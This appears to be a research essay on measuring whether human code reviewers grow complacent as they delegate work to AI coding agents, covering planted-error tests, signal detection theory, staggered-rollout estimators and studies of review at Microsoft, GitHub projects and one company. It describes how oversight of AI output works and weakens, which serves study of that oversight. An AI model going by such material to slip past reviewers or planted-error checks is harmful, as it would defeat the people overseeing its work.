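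Planting errors at random times prevents reviewers from learning when to expect a test and keeps the errors from falling mostly on busy or quiet days. A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted error, since someone who rejects the invoice page over a badly named variable has not noticed the leak.

The test also needs sound outputs as controls, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, and recommends including statements that are surprising but true. Some supposedly sound outputs will contain defects that nobody has found, so the organiser should investigate every apparent false alarm before counting it as one.

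Planted errors should never be released. The organiser can keep a private list of them and automatically block the release of any change that contains one, even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should also agree in advance that some outputs over the coming months may contain planted errors, and know whether their managers will see their individual results.

### Separating skill from willingness to approve

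Suppose a reviewer's catch rate on planted errors falls from 80% to 50%, and her false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. She may have become worse at telling good work from bad, or she may now need more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

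Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Defective outputs give more on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A reviewer with a higher criterion is more willing to approve.

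*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the catch rate and FA is the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. At first, the reviewer's sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and her criterion is about 0.4. Later, they are about 2.1 and 1.0. The last two rows below show what would have happened if only one of them had changed:

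| Situation | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| After | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Only the criterion changes | 59% | 1% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 73% | 8% | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The catch rate fell by 30 percentage points in total. The higher criterion alone would have cut it by 21 points, so most of the fall is due to a greater willingness to approve.

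That willingness may be justified. If a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm and a share q of outputs are defective, the best criterion is

ln[(1 − q)/(qk)] / d′

With d′ at 2.5, the best criterion rises by about 0.6 when the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, whatever the value of k. This reviewer's criterion rose by the same amount. The shift may be calibrated trust if her agent improved that much, but it is complacency if the agent didn't improve and her original criterion was right.

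Her criterion can also appear to rise because she has stopped reading some of the changes. Suppose she approves half of all changes unread and reviews the rest as well as ever. Her catch rate falls to 40% and her false alarm rate to 2.5%, so her sensitivity appears to drop to 1.7 and her criterion to rise to 1.1. These numbers could easily be mistaken for greater reluctance to flag errors and some loss of skill. Records of viewing time would help show whether she had read the changes.

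Lower sensitivity does not always mean that the reviewer has lost skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation and training among the things that stop overseers from noticing problems.

The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches every planted error, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

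### How many errors to plant

To detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, a test needs about 290 planted errors in each period. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), with a 5% risk of reporting a change when none has occurred. Smaller changes need far more errors:

| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors needed per period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
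| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |

Measuring false alarms also requires enough sound outputs to serve as controls. Detecting a fall in the false alarm rate from 5% to 2% takes about 590 per period.

These numbers make it hard to test one reviewer. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, reviewers must check 14,500 outputs to encounter 290 errors. Thirty reviewers who each check 100 outputs a month would need almost five months to do this for a single measurement period. The test could then show whether the group's catch rate had fallen, but each reviewer would have seen only about ten planted errors.

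The calculation also treats every planted error as an independent trial. If some reviewers decline much more than others, the test needs a larger sample, and recruiting more reviewers helps more than giving each one more errors.

### Rare errors and reviewers who expect a test

Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but it could also change how people review. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that experience doesn't remove the effect, which researchers have also found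 in radiologists and airport screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that no target was present, while sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be overstated.

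The catch rate in a planted-error test depends on how common errors are. If 1% of an agent's outputs are defective and the organiser plants errors in another 10%, reviewers face eleven times as many errors as usual. They may object more readily as a result, in which case the test would overstate their everyday catch rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets but also led to more false alarms.

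The size of the effect in code review is unclear. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and developers rarely get such quick feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as targets when real ones became rare. A code reviewer can also run tests and reason about what a change does, which someone looking at an X-ray image cannot.

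Reviewers can also behave differently when they know about the test. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. One participant said those results made him suspect "a trap", so he checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

In a test that lasts for months, this extra caution may gradually wear off, and the falling catch rate would look like oversight erosion. The organiser can check for this by telling some randomly chosen reviewers about the test later than the others. Suppose everyone starts delegating in January, but half of the reviewers don't hear about the test until June. If the newly informed half catches more planted errors in June than the other half, the earlier group's decline probably came partly from getting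 used to the test.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it can show | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Whether any human reviewed the output | Rules that exempt low-risk work, or bots counted as reviewers |
| Silent approvals | Approvals without written feedback | Careful readings that found nothing to criticise |
| Comments per review | How much feedback reviewers wrote | Fewer faults to mention |
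| Review latency | Delay between submission and review | Time in the queue |
| Viewing time | How long reviewers had the work open | Easier outputs, or a page left open |
| Approval rate | How often reviewers accept outputs | The agent's true error rate |
| Interruptions | Problems that users noticed during the work | Length of tasks and quality of the agent |
| Edits to the draft | What people changed before use | Personal style and quality of the draft |
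| Reverts and later fixes | Some of the errors that escaped | Whether and when anyone noticed them |
| Blind audit | An estimate of how many defects escaped | Defects that the auditor also missed |
| Self-report | How carefully people think they checked | Errors they do not know they missed |
| Gaze | Where people looked and for how long | Looking without understanding |
| Planted errors with sound controls | Catch rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion | Difficulty and frequency of the errors, and awareness of the test |

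## Staggered rollouts: how the design works and what it has measured so far

A staggered rollout introduces a tool to different people or teams on different dates, so those still waiting can serve as a comparison. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in January and 70% in June. Delegating to agents may have caused the fall, but so may a reorganisation, an unfamiliar programming language or a June deadline. Teams still waiting for agents face the same deadline, so the company can use their results to estimate how its other reviewers would have done without agents.

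Researchers have used staggered rollouts and several related designs to study coding tools, and have mostly measured output. None of the studies below measured the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Subtracting one team's change from another's

Comments per pull request are a poor measure of errors caught, but they make a simple example. Team A starts delegating to agents in April and Team B does not.

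| | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3.0 comments | 2.1 comments | −0.9 |
| Team B | 2.6 comments | 2.3 comments | −0.3 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts Team B's change from March to May from Team A's, which leaves −0.6 comments per pull request. Comparing the two teams only in May would ignore that Team A wrote more comments to begin with, and comparing Team A's own March and May figures would include the effects of everything else that changed in the spring, such as a new formatting tool that made comments about layout unnecessary.

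With many workers and months, researchers usually get the estimate from a regression:

log(y) = worker effect + month effect + β × adopted

Here y is one worker's comments per pull request in one month, and "adopted" is 0 before that worker gets the tool and 1 afterwards. The worker effect accounts for reviewers who always write a lot, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect everyone, like the formatting tool. β is the remaining change after adoption, and because of the logarithm it corresponds to a proportional change of e^β − 1. Team A's comments fell to 70% of their earlier level and Team B's to 88%, so β is about −0.23, a fall of 21%.

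The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a regression on the logarithm of the number of comments can't include months in which a reviewer wrote none. Poisson regression avoids this problem by modelling the logarithm of the expected number rather than the logarithm of the observed number.

### Parallel trends and event studies

The estimate measures the effect of delegation only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe what Team A would have done without agents. It is most doubtful when teams choose their own starting dates. A team with too much work might adopt agents and also start writing shorter reviews. Its number of comments would have fallen anyway, but the difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly include that drop in the effect of the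 agents.

An event study can partly check the parallel trends assumption. Researchers line up workers by the number of months before or after adoption and estimate a separate difference from the control group for each month. If Team A's comments were already falling faster than Team B's three months before Team A adopted agents, the agents did not cause that part of the fall. Differences close to zero before adoption make parallel trends more believable but don't prove them, because a small study can miss a real difference, and a new manager might introduce agents and ask for shorter reviews in the same week.

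The catch rate in the months after adoption can show whether an effect is immediate or gradual. If the rate drops once and then stays level, delegation changed how people review, but they are not getting steadily worse. With oversight erosion, the rate would keep falling.

### How the standard regression can hide erosion

The regression above has a single β for all the months after adoption. This causes a problem when the effect grows. Suppose delegation lowers a team's catch rate by 5 percentage points in the first month and by 10 in the second, and nothing else changes:

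| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team, which starts in month 2 | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Late team, which starts in month 3 | 80% | 80% | 75% |

The effect averages −6.7 points over the teams' three team-months with agents, but the standard regression on their catch rates gives −2.5 points.

The regression gets this number by averaging two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early team's catch rate falls by 5 points while the late team's stays at 80%, so the first comparison correctly gives −5. Between months 2 and 3, the late team starts delegating and its catch rate falls by 5 points. The regression uses the early team as the control for this period because that team had agents in both months. But the early team's catch rate is still falling, also by 5 points, so the second comparison gives zero, as if delegation had no effect on the late team.

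If the early team's loss in its second month were 15 points instead of 10, the second comparison would give +5. The two comparisons would then cancel out, and the regression estimate would be zero, although the true average effect would be −8.3. With an even larger loss, delegation would seem to make reviewers better. Adding teams that never adopt reduces this bias but does not remove it.

Econometricians call a comparison with people who already have the treatment a "forbidden comparison". It does no harm if the effect is the same size in every month and for every group of adopters. Erosion would grow over time, so the standard regression is particularly unsuitable for finding it. Effects on output can grow too. At the company with a doubling target, He and colleagues found that developers completed about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and about 50% more as their use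 accumulated.

Two newer estimators avoid the forbidden comparisons. Suppose a third team never delegates and its catch rate stays at 80%. For each group of teams that adopted agents in the same month, the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator calculates the change in catch rate since the month before adoption, then subtracts the change among teams that do not yet have agents. This gives −5 and −10 for the early team's two months and −5 for the late team's one. Averaging these, with more weight on larger groups, gives the correct −6.7.

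Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess fit the worker and month effects using only observations without agents. They then predict what each adopter would have scored without the tool and subtract that prediction from the actual score. In this example every prediction is 80%, so the answer is again −6.7.

Both estimators need a team that has not started using agents yet. Without the third team, neither could estimate the effect in month 3. A company that gives agents to everyone within three months therefore has no comparison group for an effect that takes a year to develop.

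### What adopters produce

From January 2026, many Microsoft engineers began using two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the tools (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

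The researchers used a synthetic control instead of difference-in-differences. They compared adopters, defined as engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, with a sample of engineers who never used one, divided into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to the previous 15 months of data to estimate how the adopters' daily output moved with that of the ten groups, then used it to predict the adopters' output through April had they not adopted. All adopters are counted from the same week, so the problem with early and late adopters does not arise. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date in October 2025, they found a change of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. The gain after the actual rollout lasted for the whole period. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance.

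The engineers chose whether to adopt, so those who expected a productive spring might have been more eager to start. The bigger limitation is that the study measured neither review nor quality. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they may have missed costs such as added complexity, and they call quality the pressing open question. If Microsoft's review rules stayed the same, someone had to review the extra pull requests, but the study does not report who did or how carefully.

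One engineer in their survey described prompting the agent and then reviewing colleagues' pull requests during the 10 to 15 minutes it took to respond. This may be a good use of the time, but it resembles the situation in which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor automation badly because another task competes for their attention.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with their own weeks of no use. The data cover Copilot inside the code editor, not the command-line agent. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks, after the researchers adjusted for time spent coding and in a web browser. The increase was almost as large, 39%, in weeks of moderate use.

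Heilman and colleagues ran the same regression on the number of reviews each engineer gave, to check whether engineers wrote more in those weeks because they reviewed less. The number of reviews also rose with Copilot use, though this does not measure their quality. The regression held total coding and browser time constant, so engineers must have spent less time on average per item written or reviewed. They might only have written faster, or they might also have reviewed faster.

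Reviewers also received larger changes. In the part of the data that includes file counts, the number of pull requests touching seven or more files rose by 70% in the heaviest weeks, a larger increase than for smaller pull requests.

The study compares weeks with different levels of use instead of the periods before and after adoption, so it has no starting date from which to measure erosion. Heavy-use weeks may also have had easier tasks. The researchers tested several alternative explanations, including whether Copilot use in Word and Excel predicted pull requests (it barely did), but acknowledge that only a randomised experiment could settle the matter.

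### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of tools. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by about 36% with code completion. Agents that work alongside the developer added about 109%, and commits by autonomous agents added another 34%, for a cumulative increase of about 180%. Releases (versions packaged for people to use) rose by only about 30%. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which could not publish releases.

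Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more input from the stage before. If human effort stays fixed, even unlimited input can multiply the stage's output by no more than

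(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, the limit is 1.26. An infinite supply of code would raise that stage's output by just 26%.

This makes human review a plausible bottleneck, but the researchers inferred it from the shrinking gains. None of their six outcomes, which range from lines of code to releases, measures review. The gains could also shrink because agents write longer code for the same feature, or because developers use agents for small projects they never intended to release. The study's evidence on quality is only indirect and comes from app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but their total use in the first three months did not rise.

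Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. This keeps AI agents out of the control group, but it would be a problem for research on review. If GitHub or a large employer changed its review rules between the two years, any resulting difference in review would look like an effect of the tool.

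Their results also show why a growing effect can be hard to interpret. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits fell from its initial peak, levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the later growth came more from better models than from practice. A decline in review comments would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Someone who writes fewer comments in their eighth month with an agent may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved in the seventh.

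### More warnings in open-source code

Researchers can examine open-source code directly because it is public. Two studies by overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University used difference-in-differences with the Borusyak estimator. They measured the code with SonarQube, which scans it without running it and reports static-analysis warnings (possible faults and breaches of good practice) and a cognitive complexity score (an estimate of how hard the code is to understand).

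*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. In 401 projects with no visible earlier use of AI code editors, commits rose by 36% compared with matched projects. In 167 projects that already used such editors, commits rose by 4%, which was not statistically significant. Complexity rose by about 35% in both groups. Warnings rose by about 18% in the first group and 17% in the second, although the second increase could be due to chance.

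Agarwal and colleagues suggest that sorting and reviewing changes held back output in the second group, but they did not measure review as an outcome. A few differences from the control projects were already significant before adoption. For example, complexity in the second group was significantly higher two months before the first agent pull request, which weakens the case that agents caused the whole increase.

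*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the earlier of the two studies, followed 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers dated each project's adoption from its Cursor configuration files. Commits rose by 55% in the first month, but the gain was gone by the third, while warnings and code complexity stayed higher.

The researchers also ran the standard regression and the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator on the same projects:

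| Outcome | Borusyak and colleagues | Standard regression | Callaway–Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |

All three estimators show that projects added more code, but their results for quality differ. He, Miller and colleagues point out that many monthly groups of adopters had fewer than 100 projects, which makes the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimates noisy. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 95% intervals for warnings don't overlap. The Callaway–Sant'Anna interval runs from about −30% to +14%, and the Borusyak interval from about +18% to +44%. In this study, the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimates adjust for project size before adoption, while the Borusyak estimates adjust for current size, which Cursor may have changed.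 The researchers advise caution about the quality results, and I would be similarly cautious about the figures for warnings and complexity in the study of agents by Agarwal and colleagues, which also relies on the Borusyak estimator.

More warnings don't necessarily mean that reviewers missed more faults, since they may have noticed many of the problems and decided to accept them. In a sample of warnings from the Cursor projects, the largest increases were in naming, leftover code, complexity and style. Warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 per project per month and security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8, but this was a simple before-and-after comparison. If the code did become more complex, though, each fault probably took longer to find, so reviewers who spent the same time as before would have caught fewer.

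Some evidence points the other way. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports on a University of Chicago study in which organisations that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, while their rates of fixes and reverts did not worsen. These rates are a closer measure of escaped defects than style warnings are, but they count only the errors that somebody noticed and repaired.

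### Studies with review among their outcomes

Three further studies measured aspects of review, though two concern code completion and the third an automated reviewer. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), projects with GitHub Copilot accepted about 6% more contributions, but coordination time rose by about 8%. Coordination time, like review latency, does not measure how carefully anyone read the code.

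*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares core contributors, who do much of a project's maintenance, with other contributors after Copilot's launch. Relative to the others, core contributors reviewed about 6% more pull requests, a borderline significant difference, and reviewed in about 5% more projects, while their commits fell by about 30%. (The paper reports a fall of 42.9%, but its coefficient of −0.357 converts to 30%.) Experienced contributors therefore seem to have spent more of their effort checking other people's work, though the study does not show how well they checked it.

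*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used difference-in-differences to study projects that adopted GitHub's automated reviewer. The review workload of maintainers, who decide what to merge, rose at first because people submitted more pull requests. Human submissions later declined, but the increase in bot submissions continued. After adoption, people's pull requests got through review faster, while those from bots took longer. Most of these bots followed fixed rules, and accounts run by AI agents produced only 1.7% of the pull requests, so the result may not apply to agents.

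These studies measured how much reviewing people did and how long it took. Lijo's model predicts that reviewers with less time per change catch fewer errors, but none of the studies tested that prediction.

### Reviewers who work for both groups

Difference-in-differences assumes that one person's adoption does not affect the people in the control group. That may be reasonable for writing code, where Heilman and colleagues found that an engineer's Copilot use predicted a difference of only 1–2% in teammates' output. The assumption is much harder to defend for review, because the same person often reviews work from people who use agents and people who don't.

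Suppose a reviewer at the online shop averages three comments per pull request. Half of her colleagues (the adopters) start delegating to agents and send her twice as many changes. With less time for each change, she now averages two comments on the adopters' pull requests and 2.4 on the non-adopters'. Comments fell by 1.0 for adopters and 0.6 for non-adopters, so the estimated effect is −0.4. That is less than half of the true effect on the adopters' pull requests, and it leaves out the harm to the non-adopters'. If she instead took time only from the agents' changes and gave some of it to the non-adopters, the estimate would overstate the effect on the adopters' pull requests.

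Another problem is deciding who counts as an adopter. In both Microsoft studies, engineers count as exposed to the tool only if they use it. Someone who never delegates but spends every afternoon reviewing agents' code would count as unexposed, even though their reviewing has probably changed more than most engineers' has.

Researchers could avoid shared reviewers by comparing teams that never review one another's work. But adoption tends to follow review connections. In the study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, engineers had 54% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI if at least a quarter of the colleagues they traded reviews with had recently used it than if none had. The remaining non-adopters are therefore likely to be in distant parts of the company, where the work may be different and the parallel trends assumption less believable.

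### Rules that change for everyone at once

Companies often change their review rules while they introduce agents. Suppose that in May the online shop lets an automated reviewer approve low-risk changes. If this affected every team equally, the month effect would absorb it. But if agents write most of the low-risk changes, the rule will remove more human reviews from teams that delegate, and the difference-in-differences estimate will include the whole gap as an effect of delegation.

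That is a mistake only for some questions. If the shop adopted the rule because agents had overwhelmed its reviewers, introducing agents did reduce the number of human reviews. But the reduction doesn't show whether any individual reviewer became less careful. A rule requiring two human approvals on every change could also hide a decline in care, since the second reviewer may catch what the first now misses.

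A company's decisions about which tools to keep can cut a study short. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their analysis on April 29, shortly before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences. Their 16 weeks of data showed that the gain in output did not disappear quickly, but a decline in review could take longer to develop.

### A rollout that could detect erosion

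A company could solve several of these problems by randomly choosing when each team starts delegating. For example, a large company whose engineers review one another's work in 24 separate circles could draw lots to set the order. Nobody delegates for the first two months of measurement. Four circles then start, and four more follow every two months until the last four start a year after measurement began. Random order removes the connection between a team's starting date and its workload, manager or enthusiasm, so the parallel-trends assumption no longer depends on finding similar teams. Assigning whole circles keeps most reviewers from serving both teams that have started and teams that haven't.

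Some changes would still cross between circles, so the researchers should define treatment by each reviewer's exposure, meaning the share of the changes they review that agents wrote and how long they have been reviewing agents' work. Reviewers can seek out or avoid agents' work, so exposure is not random even if the starting dates are. The researchers can address this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in exposure that the starting dates created. Records of tool use would show whether people in the waiting circles were quietly using agents already.

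The study would measure how often reviewers catch planted errors and how often they wrongly flag sound outputs. Every circle, including those that have not started delegating, should get test changes from the same pool, at the same frequency and written by the same version of an agent. Otherwise, the catch rate might appear to fall only because newer agents make subtler mistakes. Testing every circle also keeps awareness of the test from biasing the comparison, provided that its effect wears off at the same rate in all circles.

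This would take many reviewers. The earlier comparison of two periods needed about 290 planted errors in each period to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. Difference-in-differences also compares two groups, which adds noise, so it needs about 540 errors per group in each period. If one change in 50 contains a planted error and each person reviews 100 changes a month, each reviewer will see about six planted errors in three months. The study would then need about 90 reviewers in each group, and more if people in the same circle tend to improve or decline together.

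The company should keep its review rules fixed until the last circle has started, or randomise any change to them separately. Researchers would then estimate the catch rate for each month since delegation began, using one of the estimators that avoid forbidden comparisons. They would also need blind audits of the agents' ordinary work to judge how much of any fall in the catch rate was due to calibrated trust.

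## A company that set out to double its output, and what happened to code review

The company with the doubling target gave He and colleagues its records from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the average developer went from about 21 pull requests a month to about 44. This was not a controlled trial, since developers chose when to start using AI, the review process changed along the way, and nobody planted errors to test reviewers.

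### The company and its records

The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. It is young and enthusiastic about AI, and it pays for commercial coding tools without capping their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal, later made public, of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month, a count that doesn't reflect how carefully reviewers checked the code.

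He and his colleagues consider the company close to a best case for AI adoption, so most other companies should probably expect smaller gains in output. Their code review might also change less, because less extra code would reach reviewers.

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, excluding those submitted by bots. Most estimates are based on the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 used an AI coding tool at some point and 113 had no recorded use.

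The researchers dated each developer's adoption from the usage logs of Cursor and Claude Code. These logs are incomplete, since Cursor's begin in February 2025 and Claude Code's in July 2025, and some other tools had none. The company also labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and 36 of the 113 apparent non-users had submitted at least one labeled pull request. When the researchers also counted these labels as evidence of adoption, their standard estimate of the effect on output rose from 42% to 51%, so the gaps in the logs had probably hidden part of the effect.

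To tell human reviews from automated ones, He and colleagues looked for known bots, telltale usernames and service email addresses, then for accounts that repeatedly posted nearly identical text. They settled borderline cases by hand. They also excluded individual reviews that matched a tool's template, even those from a person's account. But a review could still count as human and substantive if a developer asked an AI for comments and posted them under her own name, so the true decline in written human feedback may be larger than the measured one.

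### Twice the output per developer

Developers submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in an average month from January to April 2025. Turnover does not explain the increase, because the 246 developers who were active throughout the study raised their output by a factor of 2.3. But the increase also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same month, and estimate that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. Most of that gain comes from accumulated use, and this part is less certain because productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster.

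Adoption fairly clearly increased output, but the estimated size of the average effect depends heavily on the method. The standard regression estimates a 42% increase, or 22% with a separate effect for each calendar month. The Borusyak and Callaway–Sant'Anna estimators, which use only developers without AI as controls, give 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. Few such developers remained by early 2026, and their output was rising as well, so these estimators attribute more of the growth to general changes over time.

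The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Reviewers had more pull requests to review, and the typical one was longer.

### Fewer changes with a human reviewer

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Pull requests per author rose to 2.09 times the earlier level, so the number of authors must also have grown to about 1.5 times (3.1 divided by 2.09). The number of reviewers therefore kept up with the number of authors, but not with the increase in each author's output.

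The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking the human share shortly after the company announced its target. Automated review replaced some human review instead of only adding to it. Late in the study, the company also began letting some changes go through AI review and automatic approval.

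The remaining human reviews contained less writing. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but the number of silent approvals they gave roughly doubled.

Some of the silent approvals may reflect a sensible division of labour, with reviewers looking carefully at the design. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 71% of surveyed developers at a large software company said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Developers interviewed for the study explained that AI could deal with the smaller problems first.

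Waiting times suggest that reviewers were overloaded. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge, which the slowest tenth of changes exceeded. Across all changes, it rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because fewer changes received a substantive human review. Among changes that did receive one, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

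### From shares to totals

A falling share of a growing total can still be an increase. The table starts with 100 pull requests in early 2025 and applies the company's growth and review shares:

| | Early 2025 | End of study | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Human review without a written comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
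| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

People at the company still reviewed code, and they commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes that no second person reviewed rose about ninefold. Their authors may have read these changes, although an author who delegated the work may have read little of the code.

These totals are approximate. The growth in volume is measured against January to April 2025, but He and colleagues do not give the starting months for the review shares. This especially affects the ninefold figure, which depends on the small share without human review at the start. If review coverage in early 2025 was 85% instead of 89%, the increase was between six- and sevenfold, and if it was 92%, about twelvefold. The growth in substantive reviews is also uncertain. The share of merged pull requests with a substantive review peaked at about 48%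 before the target, and starting from that peak would reduce the growth from two-thirds to about a third.

The totals agree with the figures for individual reviewers. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer did about 1.1 times as many substantive reviews and gave about 1.9 times as many silent approvals. This is close to what He and colleagues report for the median reviewer, whose substantive reviews stayed flat while silent approvals doubled.

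### Why AI-written changes did not get less review

He and his colleagues found no sign that reviewers paid less attention to AI-written changes than to others, as would be expected if they had become careless about AI's work in particular. After June 2025, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge, went through no more rounds of revision, and were about as likely to have a human reviewer.

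This is compatible with the company-wide decline because the comparison is between changes from the same month. Suppose humans review 89% of each kind of change, AI-written and other, in one month and 68% of each a year later. The gap is zero in both months, although coverage has fallen by 21 percentage points. Since the same people review both kinds, a large increase in AI-written code can reduce the attention both receive. By the end of the study, about 90% of changes had the AI label, which left few others to compare them with.

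The extra comments and time don't establish that reviewers were more careful with AI's work. He and colleagues interpret them as signs of greater engagement, partly because the number of revision rounds did not rise. But reviewers may also have needed to ask more questions about code that the person submitting it had not written, and the time before a merge includes hours when nobody was reading.

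In the developer-level regression, the average number of comments on a developer's pull requests rose after June 2025 whether or not the developer used AI, which is harder to reconcile with review becoming less thorough. Since a smaller share of changes received written reviews, the comments may have become concentrated on fewer changes. Longer discussions between authors and reviewers could also have raised the average.

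Open-source AI projects provide a partial parallel. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations and finds that AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than other pull requests to have a human reviewer besides the author. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from prolific contributors rather than a general habit of accepting AI's code without review. Human review of the other pull requests held steady at about 80%, unlike at the company. However, only 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI help by the end of the study, so the projects' reviewers probably faced much less extra work than the company's.

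### Which changes AI adoption caused

Because adoption dates were staggered, He and colleagues could estimate the effect of AI on output. They had no comparison group for the decline in human review coverage, because automated reviewers examined changes from AI users and non-users alike and their spread affected the whole company at once. The researchers therefore describe the company-wide trends in review without estimating how much of them AI adoption caused.

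The surge in code is the most natural explanation, because reviewers probably could not have read three times as many changes as thoroughly as before. But automated reviewers were also improving, and the company might have let them replace some human reviews even if output had not grown. The output target may have had its own effect by rewarding people for merging changes. Data from one company cannot separate these explanations. A company that strictly required human approval might have had longer review queues instead.

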